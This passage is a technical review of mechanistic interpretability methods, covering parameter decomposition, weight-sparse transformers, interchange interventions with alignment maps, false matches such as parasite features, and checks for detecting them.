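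In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Besides random cuts, they used adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. This produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of subcomponents, and how much of its original training would have been enough to reach the same loss.

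| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents that the method marks as important thus leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

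The method found a step that several attention heads share. Two subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, make these heads attend to the previous token. Removing the interaction between the two eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been moderate or strong. A search of single heads would probably have attributed the whole step to one head in the second layer, which mostly attends to the previous token.

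A simple explanation can easily leave things out. In another example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Six subcomponents can raise this to 0.895. They form two pathways, one that carries information about gender forward from "princess" and another that uses "lost" to predict a pronoun. But when the optimiser could shrink the other subcomponents in the most damaging way, the probability fell below 0.0005. An explanation with 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443, but the researchers did not try to understand all 150.

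They also don't know how demanding this test should be, because an optimiser can break a correct explanation by exploiting random noise in unused parts of a network. Their decomposition held up moderately well after 20 optimisation steps but failed completely after 160. The decomposition shows how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular input, but not the rule that connects them, so it doesn't yet provide an algorithm that someone could run.

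### Training with few weights

Another approach is to train networks whose parts have little chance to become entangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

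Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. One model used nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detected the opening quotation mark, and another recorded whether it was single or double. An attention head later used the first neuron's output to find the mark and copied its type from the second.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Because the average falls as the text gets longer, the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the circuit, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake they had not seen.

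The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some entanglement remains too, since the circuits for harder tasks include neurons that do other jobs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters and tested the rules on new text. The rules were reliable for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, which is far more than the 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones but still a small minority.

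Even a clear circuit may not be the one the full model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) applied the search for small circuits to a nonsense task, following male names with "is" and female names with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy. A more realistic task was to choose a pronoun for the first of two people. The search used only sentences about a man and a woman, and it often found circuits that failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got about 81% of those sentences right. These results are stronger evidence against the search procedure than against sparse training.

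Sparsity also seems to help only if it is present during training. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it further to recover some of its accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more distinct groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes were slightly larger than before and overlapped at least as much.

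### Three explanations for a missing part

When researchers fail to find a step, their tools may not be good enough, the network may carry out the step with parts that can't be separated, or it may not follow the algorithm at all. Further failed searches do little to show which explanation is right, because we would expect them under all three.

If a better tool finds the part and the match holds on new inputs, the earlier failure probably came from the tools. In the pair-matching network, for example, a learned rotation found variables that a search through groups of neurons had missed. Researchers can also build a network that follows a known algorithm, entangle its parts and check whether a tool recovers them. If it can't, its failure on other networks is weak evidence that the parts are absent. Such tests can also catch tools that find too simple an answer, like the replacement model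 in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which matched a known system's behaviour but did not show its intermediate steps.

If parts of a network can't be separated, this should cause detectable errors. The three-feature network is accurate when one feature is active but makes errors when several are, and the size of these errors can be calculated from the angles between the features' directions. Similar errors in a larger network would suggest that it represents the algorithm's variables but lacks the room to keep them apart. It is also unclear whether separating the parts always makes a network perform worse. Sparse training reduces ability for a given number of weights, but this may be partly because sparse networks are hard to train.

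The best evidence that a network doesn't follow an algorithm is a rival explanation that passes tests the algorithm fails, as ordinary addition did for the month questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Mistakes can also be evidence, since a model that counted brackets exactly would not do worse on longer lists. But correct answers don't show that a network follows the algorithm. The trained skull network gets the whole picture right without any sign of reusing one side for the other.

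There may also be no short algorithm to find. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". One sign of this would be explanations that keep growing as the tests get stricter, as one did when it went from six subcomponents to 150. But that result comes from a single sentence in a small model, which is too little to establish a trend, and better subcomponents might shorten the explanation again.

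None of these explanations is needed for Morrison and colleagues' 2x + 2 networks, because the two candidate algorithms did not differ in any way the tools could detect. All three remain possible for their image classifiers. Interchange interventions on single shapes could help choose between them. If the interventions identified the detectors in networks built to have joint or separate detectors, but found neither kind in the trained classifiers, the tool would be less likely to be at fault.

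## False matches and how to detect them

A network can pass an interchange intervention test for an algorithm it doesn't use. The usual cause is the alignment map, the invertible transformation that researchers apply to a layer before swapping activations. A rotation is a simple alignment map, and some researchers have tried much more flexible ones. A more flexible map can compute more of the algorithm itself, just as a powerful probe can compute a value that the network never computed.

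### A map that makes the comparison

Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe a small circuit that shows how a false match can arise. It receives the same four inputs as the pair-matching algorithm and has two intermediate values. The first is whether the first two inputs are equal, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. The second is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in a single step and copies to the output. The circuit therefore never separately computes whether the last two inputs are equal, but an alignment map can still give it a coordinate for that result.

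| First pair (circuit) | Final answer (circuit) | First coordinate (map) | Second coordinate (map) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Yes | Equal | Equal |
| Equal | No | Equal | Different |
| Different | Yes | Different | Different |
| Different | No | Different | Equal |

The second coordinate always gives the correct verdict on the second pair, because the answer is yes exactly when the two verdicts agree. If the base is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source is 0, 1, 0, 0, the base's coordinates are "equal, different" and the source's are "different, equal". Moving the source's second coordinate into the base gives "equal, equal", which the map turns back into "equal, yes". The circuit then outputs yes, as the pair-matching algorithm predicts. Every other swap also succeeds, but only because the map computes the second verdict before the swap and the new answer after it. A rotation could not do this, because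 the second coordinate is a non-linear function of the circuit's two values.

### Any algorithm for any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a general version of this result. With no limits on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task can reach a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ends, as with strings of text.
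- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that agrees with the order of the layers, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
- The network solves the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in their vocabulary.

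The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Each input has its own point in the layer's activation space, and an unrestricted map can move these points anywhere. The proof arranges them so that some coordinates hold the values of the algorithm's variables, while the spare coordinates preserve the values from earlier layers. A swap then produces a combination of coordinates that may not belong to any single input. The algorithm gives an answer for this combination, and by the third assumption, some activations make the later layers give that answer. Every swap succeeds if the map turns each combination back into activations that produce its answer.

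The map is effectively a lookup table of the algorithm's predictions, and the paper calls it "a form of extreme overfitting". Building it requires knowing all of the network's activations and the correct result of every swap. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a map learned from a sample of inputs will work on other inputs, or that gradient descent will find a good map.

### Matches in untrained networks

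The paper's experiments show that the problem also arises with trainable maps. The flexible maps were reversible neural networks, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it. In a pair-matching network with 16 neurons per layer, rotations gave much lower scores in the third layer than in the first, as in the original study of distributed alignment search (DAS). With the flexible maps, the algorithm with both verdicts scored close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent evidence about where the network combines the verdicts disappeared. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

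The flexible maps did not match every algorithm. The algorithm that stores only the first object's identity scored about 50% with every type of map, and further experiments suggested that the maps were too small to extract that identity. So a low score can also reflect the limits of the map.

In their 2023 paper on DAS, Geiger and colleagues could raise the IIA of random networks above chance only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They took this as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure, but that conclusion holds only for the small networks they tested. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable angles, while one of the 4,096 coordinates in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has over eight million. Fewer of these angles matter if researchers swap only a few coordinates, but checking a small network still tells them little about whether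 DAS is reliable on a large one.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also tests language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a flexible map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size almost perfectly. The untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover these false matches.

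The largest model's accuracy began to improve after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, while the IIA for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This seems to favour rotations, although the researchers say they can't formally justify that preference. The IIA for rotations was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotations may also have learned some of the task.

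The flexible maps passed an ordinary test on held-out sentences, but their IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A random split would not have revealed this, because the same names appear in both sets.

Because of such failures, Geiger and colleagues want a match to help predict behaviour on untested inputs. Suppose a model decides whether a price lies between two limits, and researchers have located its variables using prices in dollars. The match should then help them predict whether the model will also succeed with prices in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict behaviour on variants like this.

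### Thousands of explanations for one small network

One network can match several algorithms even without a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the exclusive-or of two bits. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They first ran each circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. A neuron often allows more than one interpretation. For example, if its activation is the sum of the two inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. Counting both 1 and 2 as "true" makes the neuron an "or" gate, while counting only 2 as "true" makes it an "and" gate. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

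They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching for groups of neurons that matched their variables. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes, the numbers grew quickly.

| Median number found | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
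|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect matches for candidate algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

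These totals are probably worse than they would be in practice, because the tasks are so simple. Apart from small amounts of noise, exclusive-or has only four inputs, so a circuit passes by getting four answers right. There are only 16 ordered pairs of inputs on which to test swapping a variable. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network may really contain two copies of a step. Still, two different algorithms achieved a perfect IIA in the same network, so a perfect score doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits.

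Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out as well as those it includes. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls a network's behavior may be enough for someone who wants only that, but uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which steps the network takes.

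### Swaps through a dormant direction

Rotations can also produce misleading results, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, argued. If researchers swap only the activity along a single direction v of length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h_b + (v · (h_s − h_b))v

where h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is −1 for the base and 1 for the source, but the later layers ignore it. The second would change the output if it became active, but it is 0 for every ordinary input. The activations are therefore (−1, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source.

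Swapping either neuron alone has no effect on the output. But if v points halfway between the two, at (0.71, 0.71), the swap gives (0, 1), which activates the dormant neuron and changes the output. The direction seems to hold a variable that the network uses, although the information came from the first neuron and the effect came from the second. Swapping the whole layer would reveal the problem, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. The paper shows that the illusion also occurs with subspaces of several dimensions, including when a model completes sentences with the right name.

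Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such a swap isn't necessarily flawed. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both papers. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues pointed out that a genuine variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. For instance, an earlier layer might write a variable to both neurons, giving (−1, −1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source, while later layers read only the second neuron. The halfway direction would then be the right one to swap, even though half of what it changes has no effect. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also argued that a match found by DAS is still useful for predicting and controlling the model.

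The reply shows that a match can be genuine even if it involves an ignored direction. In the genuine example, though, the second neuron varies with the variable even without intervention, and the swap produces activations that also occur on ordinary inputs. The second neuron in the misleading example never varies on its own, so the swap produces activations that no ordinary input does. A misleading match may let researchers control the output, but it doesn't describe how the network normally reaches its answer.

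### Parasite features

Denis Sutter and colleagues describe a broader type of false match, in which the direction that changes the output is active in normal use. Their example is an absurd algorithm that chooses a singular verb if the subject is a man and a plural verb if the subject is a woman, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't do this, but suppose someone adds a neuron to one that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. The model behaves as before, yet an alignment map can link this neuron to a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping the linked coordinate then makes it look as though gender determines the form of the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

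With a linear alignment map, swapping one coordinate gives

h′ = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b))w

Here the map reads the coordinate along the direction r and writes the new value along the direction w. The two directions are the same in a rotation, but they can differ in other linear maps as long as r · w = 1.

In this example, the first number in each pair is the gender neuron's activity and the second is the activity along the verb direction. Later layers favour a singular verb if the second number is negative and a plural verb if it is positive. "Man" gives (−1, −2) and "woman" gives (1, −2), where the second number is negative because both subjects are singular.

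| Map | r | w | "Man" after a swap with "woman" | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation halfway between the two | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | Singular |
| Linear map | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | Plural |

In this example, no rotation can move the second number by more than 1, which isn't enough to change the verb. The linear map reads only gender and can amplify its effect on the verb as much as needed.

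Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

The right-hand side is the amplification needed to change the output. Along the reading direction, the two groups of inputs are at least 2δ_disc apart. Along the writing direction, ε_max is the largest distance of any activation from the centre, and δ_steer is the distance from the centre at which the output becomes reliable. The left-hand side is the most amplification the map can use without also changing the output when both inputs belong to the same group. It depends on how much inputs in the same group differ along the reading direction (ε_spread) and how close any activation comes to the threshold (ε_gap). The condition is therefore easier to meet when the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, under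 stricter assumptions.

They then found parasite features in real models, without adding any neurons. Their maps rotated the whole layer, then applied another linear transformation to only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb in held-out sentences, and the effect was stronger than with rotations alone.

Testing on new words doesn't always expose a false match. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B read review sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and had to call the sentiment positive or negative. Researchers used a map that linked entertainment to "positive" and food to "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, swapping the topic still made the intended word about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

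### Carrying the one in Llama 3.1 8B

It is implausible that gender controls verb number, so that false match is harmless. Carrying a digit is a much more plausible step in an algorithm for addition. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for methods like DAS, proposes that such a model might compute a variable for whether to carry. The variable would be true for 27 + 64 = 91 and false for 18 + 11 = 29. If the model does compute it, replacing the first sum's value with the second's should remove the carried ten and change 91 to 81.

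Rotations failed to find the carry variable in Llama. Sutter and colleagues' slightly more flexible map produced a match, with its best results in layer 20. They gave several reasons to think the map had found a parasite feature, although the usual interpretation would be that it had found the carry.

The researchers also looked for maps in which the carry controls a change of some amount other than ten. With seven, for example, 91 would become 84. No sensible addition algorithm does this, but they found a map for every amount from one to nine, each with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. The successful match with ten is therefore unsurprising.

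They also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and let the model continue.

| Change to layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Remove the matched subspace | 98.8% |
| Remove a random two-dimensional subspace (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Removing the matched subspace lowers accuracy slightly more than removing a random one, but far less than we would expect if the subspace held the carry. About 45% of pairs of final digits produce a carry, so a model that lost this information and had no substitute should make many mistakes. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of a model can compensate for what researchers remove, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the match is false.

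Finally, they mapped the subspace by moving randomly chosen prompts to points all over it and recording how each move changed the answer. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other. For comparison, they did the same for a genuine variable, the subject's grammatical number, which should control the verb. There, the singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so the same direction could both separate the inputs and change the output.

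Deciding whether a feature is a parasite is partly a matter of judgement. The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, but Sutter and colleagues give only sufficient conditions for this. One is that the directions concern unrelated things, such as gender and verb number. Carrying is related to the tens digit, so that condition doesn't apply, and the case for calling the carry feature a parasite rests on the experiments. These don't rule out a genuine carry variable elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a non-linear form.

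### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often a method goes wrong only if they know the right answer. They can ensure this by building the algorithm into a network themselves. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know where each step is. However, compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a method that works on them may fail on trained networks. InterpBench is a more realistic test because it is a collection of networks trained to implement known circuits.

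*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) offers another possible source of test cases. The researchers set a network's initial weights so that it carries out a known procedure for measuring image texture statistics, then train it on real images while limiting how far the weights can move. They aim to make networks interpretable and did not use these networks to test other methods. The known procedure would also be an imperfect guide to what the trained network does, because a small change to the weights can sometimes change an important step.

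The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's carry task has no answer key, because it is only a hypothesis that Llama computes a carry. Without a key, a benchmark can give false matches high scores. Ranking methods by their scores on this task would put the map that found the parasite feature above the rotations that found nothing, although finding nothing may be the better result.

It is often easier to know that a network lacks an algorithm than to know that it has one. An untrained network hasn't learned the task, and a competent model doesn't follow an absurd rule, so a good method should find no match in either case.

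| Network | Algorithm that should be absent | Type of map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small untrained networks | Pair matching | Rotation | No better than chance |
| Very wide untrained networks | Pair matching | Rotation | Above chance |
| Untrained network, 16 neurons per layer | Pair matching | Non-linear | Over 80% |
| Untrained Pythia models | Order of two names | Non-linear | Nearly perfect |
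| Llama 3.1 8B | Carry changes the sum by 1 to 9 | Rotation, then a linear map of two coordinates | At least 96.6% |

The scores come from different tasks, so they don't rank the maps precisely. But they show that a score of 80% or even 97% means little until researchers know what the same kind of map scores when there is nothing to find. Control tasks for probes are based on the same reasoning, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that a 2024 study by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already adapted such tasks to interventions.

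### What each check rules out

No single check catches every kind of false match.

| Check | What it can catch | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network | A map that creates a match from random structure | Misses matches that exploit something the network learned for another purpose |
| Repeat the search with an absurd algorithm | A map flexible enough to join unrelated directions | Doesn't help to choose between sensible algorithms |
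| Test sensible rivals on the same part | A part that fits several algorithms | Covers only the rivals that someone has proposed |
| Use new names, words or formats | A map that has memorised its training examples | Can miss parasite features |
| Compare activations after a swap with ordinary ones | A dormant direction | Can miss parasite features that act through an active direction |
| Plot where inputs lie and where outputs change | Parasite features and dormant directions | Hard to do with more than two or three dimensions |
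| Remove the subspace, and random ones of the same size | A subspace that the network doesn't need | Backup parts can make a genuine step look unnecessary |
| Search inside the subspace for the step's inputs | A subspace that holds only the ingredients, as in BERT's ninth layer | Can miss ingredients that the search can't separate |

The first two checks are the easiest to add to an existing study because they reuse the same search with a different network or algorithm. For a fair comparison, researchers have to keep the type of map, the number of swapped coordinates and the amount of training data the same. The absurd algorithm also has to require about as large a change to the output as the real candidate, as the changes of one to nine did for the carried ten.

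Researchers can also test a match by predicting something that doesn't involve the alignment map, such as the sparse transformer's mistakes with brackets in long lists. The map could not have produced those mistakes, because the model made them without anyone changing its activations.
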